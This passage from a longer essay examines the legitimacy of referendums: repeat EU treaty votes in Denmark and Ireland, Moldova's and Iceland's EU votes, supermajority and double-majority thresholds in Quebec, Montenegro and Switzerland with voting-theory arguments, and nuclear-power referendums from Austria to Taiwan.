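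The government's own leaflet weakens the case. It assured voters that the Community could adopt no important new policy without a British minister's consent. The Single European Act then allowed other governments to outvote Britain on a wide range of laws. This removed a safeguard on which the government had invited voters to rely. It was closer to a change in the terms voters had accepted than to a decision made under those terms, although Parliament approved it on their behalf.

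Under British law, Parliament's approval was enough to authorize the later treaties, with or without the 1975 referendum. But politicians who cited that referendum to show that the British people had agreed to the EU of the 2010s were claiming too much. Nobody under 59 in 2016 had been old enough to vote in 1975.

Other countries have tried to limit how much one approval can cover. Ireland's Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that the government could not ratify the Single European Act without amending the constitution, which requires a referendum. The Irish have voted on every major EU treaty since. Estonia's Supreme Court narrowly upheld the rescue fund in 2012, but held that a new treaty transferring substantially more power would need the people's approval again. Germany's constitutional court also enforces limits on how much power the country may transfer. Britain's Parliament passed a similar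 referendum requirement in 2011, but it would have applied only to future treaties, and most of the changes people were complaining about had already been made.

A country's relationship with the EU can also change after its voters reject membership. Norway takes part in the single market through the European Economic Area (EEA), an agreement that also covers Iceland and that Swiss voters rejected in 1992. Portfolio's *Északon újrarajzolódnak az európai integráció határai* (2026), an analysis on a Hungarian business site, describes how EU rules on energy, digital services and the environment have gradually reached Norway through this agreement. Norwegians who rejected membership in 1994 to keep decisions in Oslo did not choose this gradual extension of EU rules.

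### Repeat votes in Denmark and Ireland

Asking voters about each new treaty avoids treating an old approval as consent to new changes. But every member state has to ratify a new treaty, so, as the Carnegie Endowment (2015) notes, a single No can stop it for all of them. After French and Dutch voters rejected a constitutional treaty in 2005, governments abandoned it. When Danish and Irish voters rejected treaties, their governments negotiated concessions and held second votes.

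| Treaty | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|
| Maastricht (Denmark) | June 1992: 49.3% Yes, 50.7% No; turnout 83% | May 1993: 56.7% Yes, 43.3% No; turnout 87% |
| Nice (Ireland) | June 2001: 46.1% Yes, 53.9% No; turnout 35% | October 2002: 62.9% Yes, 37.1% No; turnout 49% |
| Lisbon (Ireland) | June 2008: 46.6% Yes, 53.4% No; turnout 53% | October 2009: 67.1% Yes, 32.9% No; turnout 59% |

None of these concessions changed the text of the treaty, but some were substantial. At a summit in Edinburgh in December 1992, the other governments agreed that Denmark could stay out of the single currency, common defence and part of the cooperation on justice, and that EU citizenship would not replace Danish citizenship. After the first vote on Nice, they declared that the treaty did not threaten Ireland's military neutrality. The Irish government also added a ban on joining a common EU defence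 to the constitutional amendment it put to voters, so that only another referendum could lift it. After the first vote on Lisbon, EU leaders agreed that each country would keep a member of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which was due to shrink under the treaty. They also guaranteed that the treaty did not affect Irish law on abortion, taxation or neutrality.

The Danish case fits the view that voters reconsidered a changed proposal. A Dane who disliked the single currency but not the rest of Maastricht had good reason to vote No in 1992 and Yes in 1993. The exemptions had real consequences. Danes voted in 2000 to stay out of the euro, and they gave up the defence exemption only in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. As Portfolio notes, they did so in another referendum.

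Between Ireland's two votes on the Nice treaty, in 2001 and 2002, the No vote rose slightly, from about 529,000 to 535,000, while the Yes vote doubled, from 453,000 to 906,000. This suggests that the government won the second vote mostly by getting its supporters to the polls, though the totals don't rule out switching in both directions. Between the two votes on Lisbon, the No vote fell from 862,000 to 595,000 while turnout rose, so some former opponents must have changed sides or stayed at home. By the second vote, Ireland was also in a severe financial crisis, which may have mattered more than the guarantees.

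Critics say that the governments kept asking until they got a Yes. *The Second Referendum Phenomenon*, a law article from 2010, describes Ireland and other member states as trying "to find a way around the result" of the first vote on Lisbon. Drawing on research in Denmark and Ireland, Atikcan explains in *Asking the public twice* that Yes campaigners had learned from earlier referendums and, the second time, emphasised the concessions they had won and the risks of rejecting the treaty again. This is compatible with either view, because a warning that a second No would isolate Ireland could be useful information about the consequences or pressure to vote Yes.

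The French and Dutch cases suggest that repeating a referendum is not always the worst option. Neither government asked voters about the constitutional treaty again. Much of its content reappeared in the Lisbon Treaty, which both countries' parliaments ratified without a referendum. A French opponent of the treaty might well have preferred a second vote, as Denmark held.

### When a second vote is fair

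The critics' best evidence is that no government planned to hold a second referendum if the first produced a Yes. Repeating the vote only after a No favours change even if settled opinion stays the same. Suppose that opinion slightly favours No, and that the weather, turnout and recent news give Yes a 40% chance in any one vote. If the government asks again only after a No, the chance of a Yes within two votes is 1 − 0.6² = 64%, and within three it is 78%. If it instead held a second vote after either result, and a third to break a tie, the chance would be only 35%. Real referendums are not independent draws like this, but a government that repeats a vote until it gets the answer it wants will get that answer more often than opinion warrants.

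Defenders of holding a second vote only after a rejection can reply that offers normally work this way. Someone who turns down a job because the pay is too low is not wronged when the employer offers more, and nobody expects the employer to ask again after she accepts. Others also rely on a treaty once a country has ratified it. This is a good reply if the second offer is better, but a candidate who gives in because the employer repeats the same offer every week has not been persuaded.

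So requiring every Yes to go to a second vote as well would be too strict. It is more plausible that a repeat vote is fair if a first Yes would also have faced one, or if the new proposal makes a binding change on an issue that led many people to vote No. In the second case, the government should also commit beforehand to accepting another No. Otherwise it could keep making small concessions and holding new votes until it won.

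The three repeat votes were held only because the first votes had been No, so whether they count as new mandates depends on what changed in between. Denmark's exemptions from the Maastricht Treaty were enough of a change. So was the promise, before Ireland's second Lisbon vote, that each country would keep its commissioner, at least for people who had voted No over that issue. Ireland's second vote on the Nice Treaty is the most doubtful case, because the ban on joining a common defence answered only one of several complaints. Atikcan notes in *The Puzzle of Double European Union Referendums* that all the second votes succeeded, so it is unknown whether the governments would have accepted another No.

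A country can also require two approvals from the start. In Estonia and Italy, among other countries, some constitutional amendments have to pass twice, with an interval between, according to an essay in Public Seminar on the British vote. The essay recommends that referendums on leaving the EU borrow from such rules, and lists second votes among the options. A rule like this gives people time to reconsider a Yes before anyone relies on it. It also makes change harder, which is a drawback if the existing arrangement is bad.

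### Moldova and Iceland

On 20 October 2024, Moldovans voted on amending their constitution "with a view to" joining the EU. Negotiations had formally begun only that June, and there was no accession treaty yet. The amendment made membership a strategic goal and declared the country's European course irreversible. It also allowed parliament to approve accession, and later revisions of the EU's treaties, by passing a law, so voters were approving terms that had not yet been negotiated and later changes to those terms.

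In Moldova's constitutional referendum, the Yes side won by 749,719 votes to 739,155, or 50.35% to 49.65%. This result depended on whether the law required a majority of all ballots or only of valid ones. ODIHR's *Republic of Moldova Presidential Election and Constitutional Referendum* (2025), the final report of an international election observation mission, notes that the electoral code required the support of a majority of those who took part. Yes had only 48.96% if the 42,518 blank and invalid ballots were counted. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Moldova's well managed presidential run-off offered voters genuine choice* records that the Constitutional Court interpreted the law as referring to valid votes and certified the Yes result on 31 October.

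The observers found that officials had run the vote professionally. But the law did not strictly require anyone to explain what a Yes or a No would lead to, and ODIHR concluded that voters' ability to make an informed choice "may have been compromised". It also reported disinformation, offers of money from abroad, and misuse of public resources by those in power in Moldova. Moldovan authorities attributed the disinformation and offers of money mainly to Russia and pro-Russian groups, but Russia denied interfering. The margin was 10,564 votes, so any of these problems could have changed the result.

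Voters inside Moldova rejected the amendment by about 55% to 45%, and citizens abroad approved it by 77% to 23%. Many of those abroad lived in EU countries, and their first-hand experience of the EU, which people at home lacked, makes their opinion valuable as testimony. But they had also chosen to move there, and those who stay abroad will feel the effects of Moldova's membership less than the people they outvoted.

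Iceland's government asked voters a much smaller question on 29 August 2026, which was whether to resume the membership negotiations suspended since 2013. The National Electoral Commission's *Results of counting in the referendum held 29 August 2026* (2026) gives 118,040 votes against and 105,339 in favour, or 52.8% to 47.2%, on a turnout of 82.6%. The vote was advisory, but Prime Minister Kristrún Frostadóttir accepted the result and said the question would not return under her government, according to Simsek's *Iceland government respects EU referendum ‘No’ vote, prime minister says* (2026).

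This procedure meets the condition for a fair sequence of votes because any accession agreement would have needed a second referendum, as Simsek explains in *Iceland rejects restarting EU membership talks in referendum, public broadcaster says* (2026). If the procedure was biased, it was biased against joining, because membership needed two Yes votes and one No was enough to end the attempt for now.

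Voters may have reason to oppose negotiations even when they could still reject the resulting terms, because learning the terms is useful only to someone whose vote might depend on them. ABC News' *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations* (2026) reports that opponents argued Iceland already had the benefits of the single market and passport-free travel without the loss of sovereignty that membership would bring. A voter who agreed might reject any treaty, and see the talks as a waste of time or as a way of building momentum towards joining.

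Fishing was the other main worry. The government said it would seek full control over Iceland's fisheries in any negotiation. Guðrún Hafsteinsdóttir, who leads the largest opposition party, doubted that any special arrangement would last. Icelanders could foresee the problem that British voters had after 1975. Staying out carries some of the same risk. Social Europe's *Iceland Needs the EU as a Political Project, Not a Market* points out that Icelanders have no more say than Norwegians over the EU laws that bind them. But the EEA agreement leaves out the EU's common fisheries policy, so people who voted No to keep control of fishing did keep it.

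## Quebec, Montenegro and Switzerland: how large a majority should an irreversible decision need?

Britain left the EU after 51.9% of voters chose to, and Moldova wrote its goal of joining the EU into its constitution after 50.35% voted Yes. Many people think such decisions should need broader support, particularly if nobody can undo them. A country can require this in three ways, each of which can block a change that a majority voted for. A supermajority rule requires a share of the vote above one half, such as 55% or two thirds. A double majority rule requires a proposal to win both the overall vote and a majority of regions or states. A quorum requires a minimum turnout, or a minimum share of all eligible voters to vote Yes.

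### Quebec: a clear majority without a number

On 30 October 1995, voters in Quebec, Canada's mainly French-speaking province, rejected sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%. The margin was about 54,000 votes out of 4.7 million, smaller than the number of ballots officials rejected as invalid, which was some 86,000. The question also mentioned offering Canada "a new economic and political partnership", so some Yes voters may have expected to remain partly Canadian.

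The federal government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could secede by its own decision. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the court answered that it could not, under either Canadian or international law. A vote for secession would have no legal effect by itself, however large the majority. But if a clear majority voted for secession on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a duty to negotiate. The court described these talks as a negotiation between two legitimate majorities, one in Quebec and one in Canada as a whole. It left politicians to decide what counts as a clear majority and a clear question.

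Parliament responded in 2000 with the Clarity Act, under which the House of Commons judges whether the question is clear before a vote and whether the majority is clear after it. The Act requires MPs to consider the size of the majority among valid votes, along with other factors, but names no figure. LawNow, a Canadian legal magazine, remarks that the Act adds little clarity. Quebec's legislature passed a law the same year making 50% plus one vote enough. In June 2026 Christine Normandin, of the pro-sovereignty Bloc Québécois, introduced *An Act to repeal the Clarity Act* in the House of Commons.

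Stéphane Dion, the minister who steered the Clarity Act through parliament, points out in *To be open to Quebec is to insist on a clear majority* that the Court did not encourage anyone to fix the threshold in advance. Leaving it open makes some sense, because 54% on a high turnout after an honest campaign is better evidence of what people want than 54% on a low turnout after a confusing one. But most of the MPs who would judge the result represent other provinces, and because they would already know the result, they could always set the required majority slightly above it.

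Setting the required majority before the vote would be fairer to voters on both sides. It would also commit the federal government to negotiating if the Yes side reached it, which may be why no federal government has wanted to name a figure. Leaving the figure open does less damage than it otherwise would, because a Yes vote in Quebec would lead only to negotiations.

### Montenegro: a threshold that both sides expected to win

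Montenegro was the smaller partner in a loose union with Serbia when its government prepared a referendum on independence for 2006. Polls showed independence slightly ahead. Existing law required only a simple majority and 50% turnout. The opposition, which wanted to keep the union, considered a boycott to push turnout below that level.

To prevent a disputed result, the EU insisted that Montenegrin independence win 55% of the valid votes, on a turnout of at least half the electorate. Both sides accepted because each thought it could win. The International Crisis Group's *Montenegro's Referendum* (2006) reports that the opposition thought at least 45% of voters would reject independence. The government was more reluctant, but its internal surveys suggested that it could reach 55%, and it feared that many of its supporters would stay at home if the EU disapproved of the vote.

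On 21 May 2006, 230,711 people voted for independence and 184,954 against, according to OSCE/ODIHR's final report, *Republic of Montenegro Referendum on State-Status* (2006). Turnout was 86.5%. Yes won 55.5% of the vote, leading by more than 45,000 votes but clearing the 55% threshold by only about 2,100. Both sides had worked hard to bring voters home from abroad. Serbia's government offered free train tickets, and Montenegro's state airline put on extra flights. The Crisis Group estimates that 25,000 non-residents may have voted.

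If between 50% and 55% of voters had chosen independence, the law would have denied it to a majority who wanted it. The Government of Serbia's *Preservation of state union in interest of both republics* records that the EU's envoy, Miroslav Lajčák, ruled out any such "grey zone" in advance and said that only a vote above 55% would count. That settled the legal position, but the result fell outside this range, so whether a disappointed majority would have accepted the rule was never tested.

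The threshold seems to have kept the opposition in the contest, and OSCE/ODIHR notes that it discouraged a boycott by making the outcome uncertain. It did less to satisfy the losers. The pro-union parties filed about 210 complaints, all of which the referendum commission rejected on its chairman's casting vote, and their members stayed away when parliament acknowledged the result.

The rules on who could vote may have mattered more than the extra five points, since a required share of the vote means little until someone has decided who can vote. Montenegro had fewer than 485,000 registered voters, and Serbia's government had listed over 260,000 Montenegrin citizens living in Serbia whom it wanted to have a vote. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the compatibility of the existing legislation in Montenegro* (2005) advised against adding them. The Commission, which advises the Council of Europe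 on constitutional law, argued with good reason that many had inherited their citizenship from their fathers without ever living in Montenegro, and that such a large change so late would look like an attempt to rig the result.

### Double majorities in Switzerland and Australia

Swiss constitutional amendments need a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, the country's regions. The government put membership of the European Economic Area to a vote under the same rule on 6 December 1992. Voters rejected it by 50.3% to 49.7%, on a turnout of nearly 79%, and the cantons rejected it by 16 votes to 7, with half-cantons counting as half a vote each.

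The proposal to join the EEA lost both the popular vote and the cantonal vote, so the cantons did not decide the outcome. If about 12,000 people had voted Yes instead of No, it would have won a national majority but still failed because it was five cantonal votes short. A 2013 proposal on family policy failed in this way, although 54.3% of voters supported it.

The usual defence of the rule is that a federation is an agreement among communities as well as individuals, so the larger communities should not be able to impose changes on the others. Uri, with about 35,000 people in 1992, therefore had the same single vote as Zurich, with more than a million. But a double majority protects only communities that oppose a change. In the EEA vote, every canton with a French-speaking majority voted Yes, Neuchâtel by about 80%, and the rest of the country outvoted them.

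Amending Australia's constitution requires a national majority and majorities in at least four of the six states. In 1977, 62% of voters supported holding elections for both houses of parliament at the same time, but the proposal failed because it won majorities in only three states.

### The case for a simple majority

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, when there are two options, simple majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions:

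1. It gives a result, which may be a tie, however people vote.
2. It treats voters alike, so that swapping two people's ballots never changes the result.
3. It treats the options alike, so that if everyone reversed their vote, the result would reverse too.
4. It responds to voters. If an option is tied or ahead and one person moves towards it, that option wins.

May's theorem helps show what rules other than simple majority give up. A 55% rule does not treat the options alike. If 53% of Montenegrin voters had chosen independence, the union would have survived, and it would also have survived if every voter had switched sides. A double majority does not treat voters alike, because if a No voter in Uri and a Yes voter in Zurich swapped votes, the national total would stay the same but Yes might win another canton.

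But the theorem does not justify the four conditions. Someone who thinks independence and union are different, because a country can leave a union later but may never be able to restore one, will reject the third condition.

The political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor provided another argument for simple majority rule in 1969. Suppose someone has to choose a voting rule before she knows what proposals will come up. She loses when a proposal she dislikes passes or one she likes fails, and she wants to lose as rarely as possible. Taylor proved Rae's conjecture that simple majority rule is best for her if every voter, including her, is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, independently of the others.

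In a group of five, a member loses 31% of the time if three votes are enough to pass a proposal. If it takes four, she loses less often when she opposes a proposal but much more often when she supports one, and overall she loses 37.5% of the time. Under unanimity she never has to accept a proposal she opposes, but the ones she supports nearly always fail, so she loses 47% of the time.

This argument is strong when applied to a parliament or a club that makes many decisions, where this year's losers may win next year. It fits a vote on independence less well. A Montenegrin who regarded himself as a Serb knew which side he was on, and a member of a permanently outvoted group cannot expect to win half the time. The calculation also assumes that losing is equally bad whether the change passes or fails, which supporters of a supermajority usually deny.

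### When opponents have more to lose

Suppose that each supporter of a change would gain 1 unit from it and each opponent would lose k units. If a share p of the population supports the change, its effect on the total, per person, is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

This is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). If each opponent would lose as much as each supporter would gain, k is 1 and the threshold is one half. The threshold rises to two thirds if each opponent would lose twice as much, and to three quarters if each would lose three times as much. Montenegro's 55% would be the right threshold if each opponent of independence stood to lose about 1.2 times what each supporter stood to gain.

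The formula assumes that people's gains and losses can be measured in a common unit and added up, which is hard to believe of Montenegro. Unionists feared for their pensions, jobs and university places in Serbia, and officials in Belgrade had hinted that Montenegrins might lose all of these. Their opponents wanted a state of their own. It is not clear how anyone would measure a pension and statehood in the same unit, and both sides had good reason to exaggerate what they stood to gain or lose.

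It also assumes that everyone on the same side has the same amount at stake, and that only the total matters, so a change that ruined a few thousand people could pass the test if it pleased enough others slightly. And it assumes that people vote for what will benefit them, which they may be unable to do when the choice is transformative.

People's sense of their own stake in a decision may itself shift with politics. The Crisis Group notes that 62% of Montenegro's population called themselves Montenegrins and 9% Serbs in the 1991 census, compared with 41% and 30% in 2003. It attributes the change mostly to the nationalist politics of the years between. The foreign minister called himself a Montenegrin, though his brother called himself a Serb.

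The formula does not show where a government should set the threshold, but it makes the case for a high one easier to question. Anyone who wants two thirds should be able to explain why opponents would lose about twice as much as supporters would gain. The formula also works in the other direction. If opponents would lose only half as much as supporters would gain, a third of the vote should be enough, and hardly anyone who argues for supermajorities accepts that.

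### Majorities that might not last

Another argument for supermajorities, which doesn't depend on comparing stakes, is that opinion fluctuates. A society would be unwise to make a permanent change because of how people felt on a single day.

Suppose that support for a proposal averages 52% and varies between possible polling days, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About two thirds of results would then fall between 49% and 55%, and a repeat vote would reject the proposal about a quarter of the time. With average support of 55%, that would happen about one time in 20, and with 60%, less than one time in 2,000.

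In practice nobody knows the average, only the result of one vote, which chance may also have shifted. Allowing for chance in both votes raises the standard deviation of their difference to 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. If people know nothing else about opinion, a 52% result has nearly a one in three chance of reversing. On the same assumptions, a repeat of Quebec's 1995 vote would have had about a 44% chance of producing a Yes majority, and a repeat of Montenegro's about a 10% chance of producing a majority against independence.

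The 3-point figure is invented, and the real variation differs widely from case to case. Norway's two votes on membership, 22 years apart, had almost the same result, while Irish support for the Lisbon Treaty rose by more than 20 points in 16 months. A 55% threshold guards against small shifts, such as those caused by bad weather on polling day, but not against the effects of a financial crisis or, as in Britain, the gradual replacement of one generation by another.

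Requiring two votes may deal with fluctuating opinion better than requiring a supermajority. If support varies independently between the votes, a proposal with average support of 52% has a 56% chance of winning a simple majority twice, but only a 16% chance of reaching 55% in a single vote. A proposal with average support of 48% has about a 6% chance of winning both votes and about a 1% chance of reaching 55%. The supermajority is therefore slightly better at stopping a change that most people oppose, but much worse at passing one that most people want.

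### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock also imagined a person choosing a rule for future decisions. To set the threshold, she weighs the harm she can expect from decisions made against her will and the time and effort of reaching agreement. The expected harm falls as the required share of votes rises, and disappears at unanimity, when she can veto anything. The time and effort rise with the required share, steeply towards the end, because each remaining holdout can demand something in return for joining.

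A person choosing a voting rule should keep raising the required majority as long as this reduces her expected harm from the group's decisions by more than it adds to the burden of bargaining. If going from 50% to 60% reduces the expected harm by 10 units and adds 4 units of bargaining, it is worth doing. If going on to 70% reduces the harm by another 6 units but adds 7 units of bargaining, she should stop at 60%. This reasoning gives no special status to one half. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to choose high thresholds for decisions that could hurt them badly and lower ones for routine business.

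This makes sense for a committee, where members can bargain until enough of them agree, but millions of voters cannot do that. At best, a high threshold encourages politicians to bargain on their behalf by adding guarantees before the vote that might win over some opponents. Montenegro's government needed every vote it could get, yet the Crisis Group observes that questions about pensions, property, health care and citizenship were still open on polling day.

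A more basic weakness is that their first cost includes harm from what the group does but not from what it fails to do. The right to veto repairs to a failing dam does little to protect someone who lives downstream. Rae's calculation counts both kinds of loss, which is why it favours a simple majority and theirs does not necessarily do so.

### Quorums and the Venice Commission's advice

In 2005 the Venice Commission found no binding international standard for turnout or majorities in votes on independence. It considered Montenegro's existing rules acceptable but recommended that the parties negotiate a stricter requirement. It preferred a minimum share of all registered voters to a 55% rule, because 55% of a very low turnout could approve a fundamental change. The EU chose to require 55% of valid votes with turnout above 50%, so the votes of about 27.5% of registered voters could have made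 Montenegro independent. In the 2006 referendum, 47.6% of registered voters voted Yes.

The Commission has since advised against most quorums. Its guidance, as set out in the Congress of Local and Regional Authorities' *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), illustrates the problem with a 50% minimum turnout. Suppose that 48% of the electorate supports a proposal, 5% opposes it and 47% intends to abstain. If the opponents vote, turnout is 53% and the proposal passes easily, but if they stay at home, turnout is 48% and it fails. The rule therefore breaks May's fourth condition, a minimal requirement for a voting rule, because voting No helps the Yes side.

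Requiring a minimum share of the electorate to vote Yes avoids this, since staying at home then has the same effect as voting No. But the requirement can defeat a proposal supported by a clear majority of those who voted. In Scotland's 1979 referendum on creating a Scottish assembly, 51.6% voted Yes, but they made up only 32.9% of registered voters, and the law required 40%. A 2025 Taiwanese referendum on restarting a nuclear plant failed under a similar rule.

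George Cunningham, a Labour MP who opposed the plan, persuaded parliament to add the Scottish rule. Many of the plan's supporters therefore regarded the rule as a trick, and they also complained that dead people still on the register counted as if they had voted No. Montenegro's threshold caused less resentment on the Yes side, partly because Yes won and partly because both sides had agreed to the threshold beforehand, as the Commission had urged.

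Its revised code accepts a minimum share of the electorate, or a supermajority, for matters of fundamental constitutional significance, such as secession (where the constitution allows it) or a change from a federal to a centralised state. It also accepts double majorities in federal and regional states. For other referendums, it recommends having no quorum.

That advice has its own drawback, since without a quorum a small share of eligible voters can amend a constitution. Serbia abolished its quorum as the Commission recommended, and two months later, in January 2022, held a vote on constitutional amendments. The Venice Commission's *Joint opinion on the constitutional and legal framework* records that 60.24% voted Yes on a turnout of 30.65%, so fewer than one in five eligible voters approved the change.

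### Who benefits from the status quo

Melissa Schwartzberg, a political theorist, makes the fullest case against supermajority rules in *Counting the Many* (2014). She objects to the argument, often made in their defense, that they protect minorities, because they protect whichever minority prefers the status quo, and that minority may well be powerful. For much of the twentieth century, senators from the American South blocked civil rights bills with the help of a rule that required two thirds of the Senate to end a debate.

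She also objects that supermajorities treat voters unequally. Under a two-thirds rule, it takes two Yes votes to balance one No. That ratio is the k of the earlier formula. Schwartzberg sees it as giving some people more votes, even if it looks like fair compensation to someone who believes that opponents have more to lose. She would rather slow majorities down with delays and further deliberation than let minorities defeat them.

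Some of the thresholds the Venice Commission lists support her suspicion. The Soviet Union's secession law of 1990 required two thirds of a republic's eligible voters to approve secession. Lithuania, which left the Union despite that law, now requires three quarters of its eligible voters to approve any constitutional change to its status as an independent democratic republic. In both cases, lawmakers used a high threshold to protect the existing arrangement.

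The best reply is that a society that rejects an irreversible change can usually still adopt it later, but one that adopts it can't go back. Quebec's sovereigntists lost in 1980 with about 40% of the vote, came very close in 1995, and can still try again. Its federalists would probably have had no second chance if they had lost. As with the repeat votes on EU treaties, the side that wants the change has to win only once. If average support is 48%, with the same 3-point variation as before, the chance of at least one Yes in three independent votes is 58% with a simple majority and 3% with a 55% threshold.

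This justifies some extra protection for the status quo, whoever benefits from it. It doesn't show that the protection has to be a supermajority, since requiring two Yes votes in a row also makes a lucky Yes less likely. The case for protection also depends on waiting doing fairly little harm. Switzerland was at least able to wait. After rejecting the EEA, it negotiated separate agreements with the EU, and 67% of voters approved the first set in 2000.

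The reply fails when inaction is irreversible too. Suppose the residents of a coastal town must decide whether to move inland before the sea wall gives way, and the law requires 60% to approve a move. If 55% vote to go, the town stays where it is and floods. The threshold has kept no options open and has let 45% of residents make a permanent decision for everyone. When both outcomes are final, irreversibility is no reason to favour either. The decision should then depend on which mistake would be worse, and staying may be the worse one.

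The two sides often disagree about whether waiting is safe. Many Quebec sovereigntists argue that French speakers are a shrinking share of Canada's population, and that if Quebec keeps postponing independence, they may eventually be too few or too assimilated to choose it. Federalists reply that Quebec protects French with its own language laws and can keep doing so within Canada. A high threshold for secession is much easier to defend if the federalists are right.

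## Votes on nuclear power in Austria, Sweden, Italy, Switzerland and Taiwan

Nuclear power plants make electricity by splitting uranium atoms, and their spent fuel stays dangerous for tens of thousands of years. As in the coastal town with the failing sea wall, neither building the plants nor banning them leaves every option open. A country that closes its plants still has the spent fuel, and by the time a country lifts a ban, its old plants may have been scrapped and its engineers may have retired.

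Voters in five countries have decided on nuclear power. These were the main votes:

| Date | Proposal | Result | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Nov 1978 | Start the finished plant at Zwentendorf | 49.5% Yes | 64% |
| Sweden, Mar 1980 | Three versions of a phase-out | 18.9%, 39.1%, 38.7% | 76% |
| Italy, Nov 1987 | Repeal the government's power to impose sites for plants | 80.6% Yes | 65% |
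| Switzerland, Sept 1990 | Allow no new plants for ten years | 54.5% Yes | 40% |
| Italy, June 2011 | Repeal the law that allowed a return to nuclear power | 94.1% Yes | 55% |
| Switzerland, Nov 2016 | Close each plant after 45 years | 45.8% Yes | 45% |
| Switzerland, May 2017 | Ban new plants, with no closing dates for old ones | 58.2% Yes | 43% |
| Taiwan, Nov 2018 | Repeal the 2025 deadline for ending nuclear power | 59.5% Yes | 55% |
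| Taiwan, Dec 2021 | Start up the unfinished fourth plant | 47.2% Yes | 41% |
| Taiwan, Aug 2025 | Restart the Maanshan plant | 74.2% Yes | 30% |
| Taiwan, Nov 2026 | End the "nuclear-free homeland" policy | 62% Yes | 63% |

### What voters could and could not say on the ballot

Austria's question was the simplest. Parliament passed a law allowing the Zwentendorf plant, on the Danube near Vienna, to start up if voters agreed, and they refused by fewer than 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Some No voters were probably voting against the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, rather than the plant. He had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave supporters of the conservative opposition a reason to vote No even though their party broadly favoured nuclear power. If one No voter in a hundred had voted Yes, the plant would have opened. Kreisky stayed and won a larger majority six months later. Parliament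 banned nuclear power within weeks of the referendum and put the ban in the constitution in 1999.

In Sweden, all three options promised to give up nuclear power eventually. The first two, called Lines 1 and 2, had the same text on the front of the ballot, under which Sweden would use at most twelve reactors, six of them already running, and close them as its need for electricity allowed. Line 2 added text on the back about saving energy and public ownership of large power plants. Line 3 would have stopped at the six running reactors and closed them within ten years. Anyone who wanted to keep nuclear power permanently could only cast a blank vote.

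In Sweden, 97% of voters chose to give up nuclear power, but 58% of voters also chose to double the number of reactors first. Line 2 beat Line 3 by only 0.4 points because voters who wanted to finish the twelve reactors were split between Lines 1 and 2. Parliament then promised to close the last reactor by 2010, a date that was on none of the ballots. It dropped the date in 1997, and in June 2010 it voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones.

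Italian voters can repeal laws by referendum but cannot write them, so a referendum could not directly ask them whether Italy should have nuclear power. In 1987 they voted on the government's power to choose sites for plants, on payments to councils that hosted plants, and on whether the state electricity company could take part in plants abroad. They repealed particular rules and did not create a constitutional ban, as La Voce di Venezia's *Nucleare, Senato approva legge delega* points out. Governments still took the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and the last Italian reactors had closed by 1990.

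In November 2016, Swiss voters refused to close the old nuclear plants by fixed dates, and six months later they banned new ones. Someone who wanted the existing plants to run for as long as they were safe, but no new ones to be built, would have voted this way both times. Voters could express this opinion because they were asked two separate questions, whereas a single vote for or against nuclear power would have hidden it.

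Taiwan's referendum question of 28 November 2026 was badly worded. It asked voters whether they wanted the government to revive the economy with nuclear power and so end the nuclear-free policy (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy*, 2026). A voter who thought the plants were unsafe had to vote against reviving the economy. The political scientist Wei-hao Huang says in ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026) that he barely saw the issue mentioned during the campaign, and that the opposition Kuomintang wanted to use it to raise turnout among its supporters in the local elections that day.

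### Accidents and polling days

Italy's first vote came 18 months after the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986, and its second came three months after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011. Silvio Berlusconi's government suspended its nuclear plans to head off the second vote, and Berlusconi said openly that he wanted to wait until public opinion had calmed down. Italy's highest ordinary court let the vote go ahead by applying the question to the revised law.

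It is easy to sympathise with Berlusconi's worry that frightened people judge badly. But an accident is also evidence. By early 2011 the world's commercial reactors had accumulated roughly 14,000 reactor-years, meaning years of operation added up over all reactors, with one accident on the scale of Chernobyl. Fukushima made two. A voter who relied on this record alone should have doubled her estimate of the risk, from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 7,000 per reactor-year. For ten Italian reactors running for 60 years, or 600 reactor-years, the chance of at least one such accident rises from

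1 − e^(−600/14,000) ≈ 4% to 1 − e^(−600/7,000) ≈ 8%

The world's reactors have since run for about 7,000 more reactor-years without another such accident, which lowers the figure to about 6%. This estimate is crude because it treats all reactors alike, though no Western country used Chernobyl's design. But it suggests that voters were right to worry more in June 2011 than in February, and that they have had only modest grounds to worry less about accidents since.

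Italian opinion has moved much further than that. The 94% of votes for repeal in 2011 exaggerates the agreement, since opponents could hope to defeat repeal by keeping turnout below 50%, but about half of the electorate did vote for it. In June 2026 a Demopolis poll found 51% in favour of restarting nuclear power, according to The Straits Times' *Italian Parliament backs Meloni's plan to restart nuclear power*. Energy prices and climate policy probably explain more of the change than the safety record.

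The Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that support is strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. Their parents remember the government banning the sale of leafy vegetables. In Paul's terms, the parents learned what it is like to live through a nuclear accident, or at least through its milder effects a thousand kilometres away. It isn't obvious whether this makes them better or worse judges of the risk.

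Nuclear accidents alone do not decide these votes. Austrians rejected the Zwentendorf plant five months before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the first to alarm the public worldwide. Sweden held its referendum largely because of that accident, yet most voters chose options that allowed more reactors.

In Taiwan, the polling date mattered more than any accident. A referendum there passes only if Yes votes outnumber No votes and equal at least a quarter of eligible voters. In August 2025, the proposal to restart Maanshan won 4,341,432 Yes votes but needed 5,000,523, according to Focus Taiwan's *Pingtung seeks full safeguards before Maanshan nuclear plant restart* (2026). Lawmakers then allowed referendums to be held on election days again. Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) attributes much of the difference in November 2026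 to this change. Turnout more than doubled, and the provisional count was 7,434,677 Yes to 4,557,768 No.

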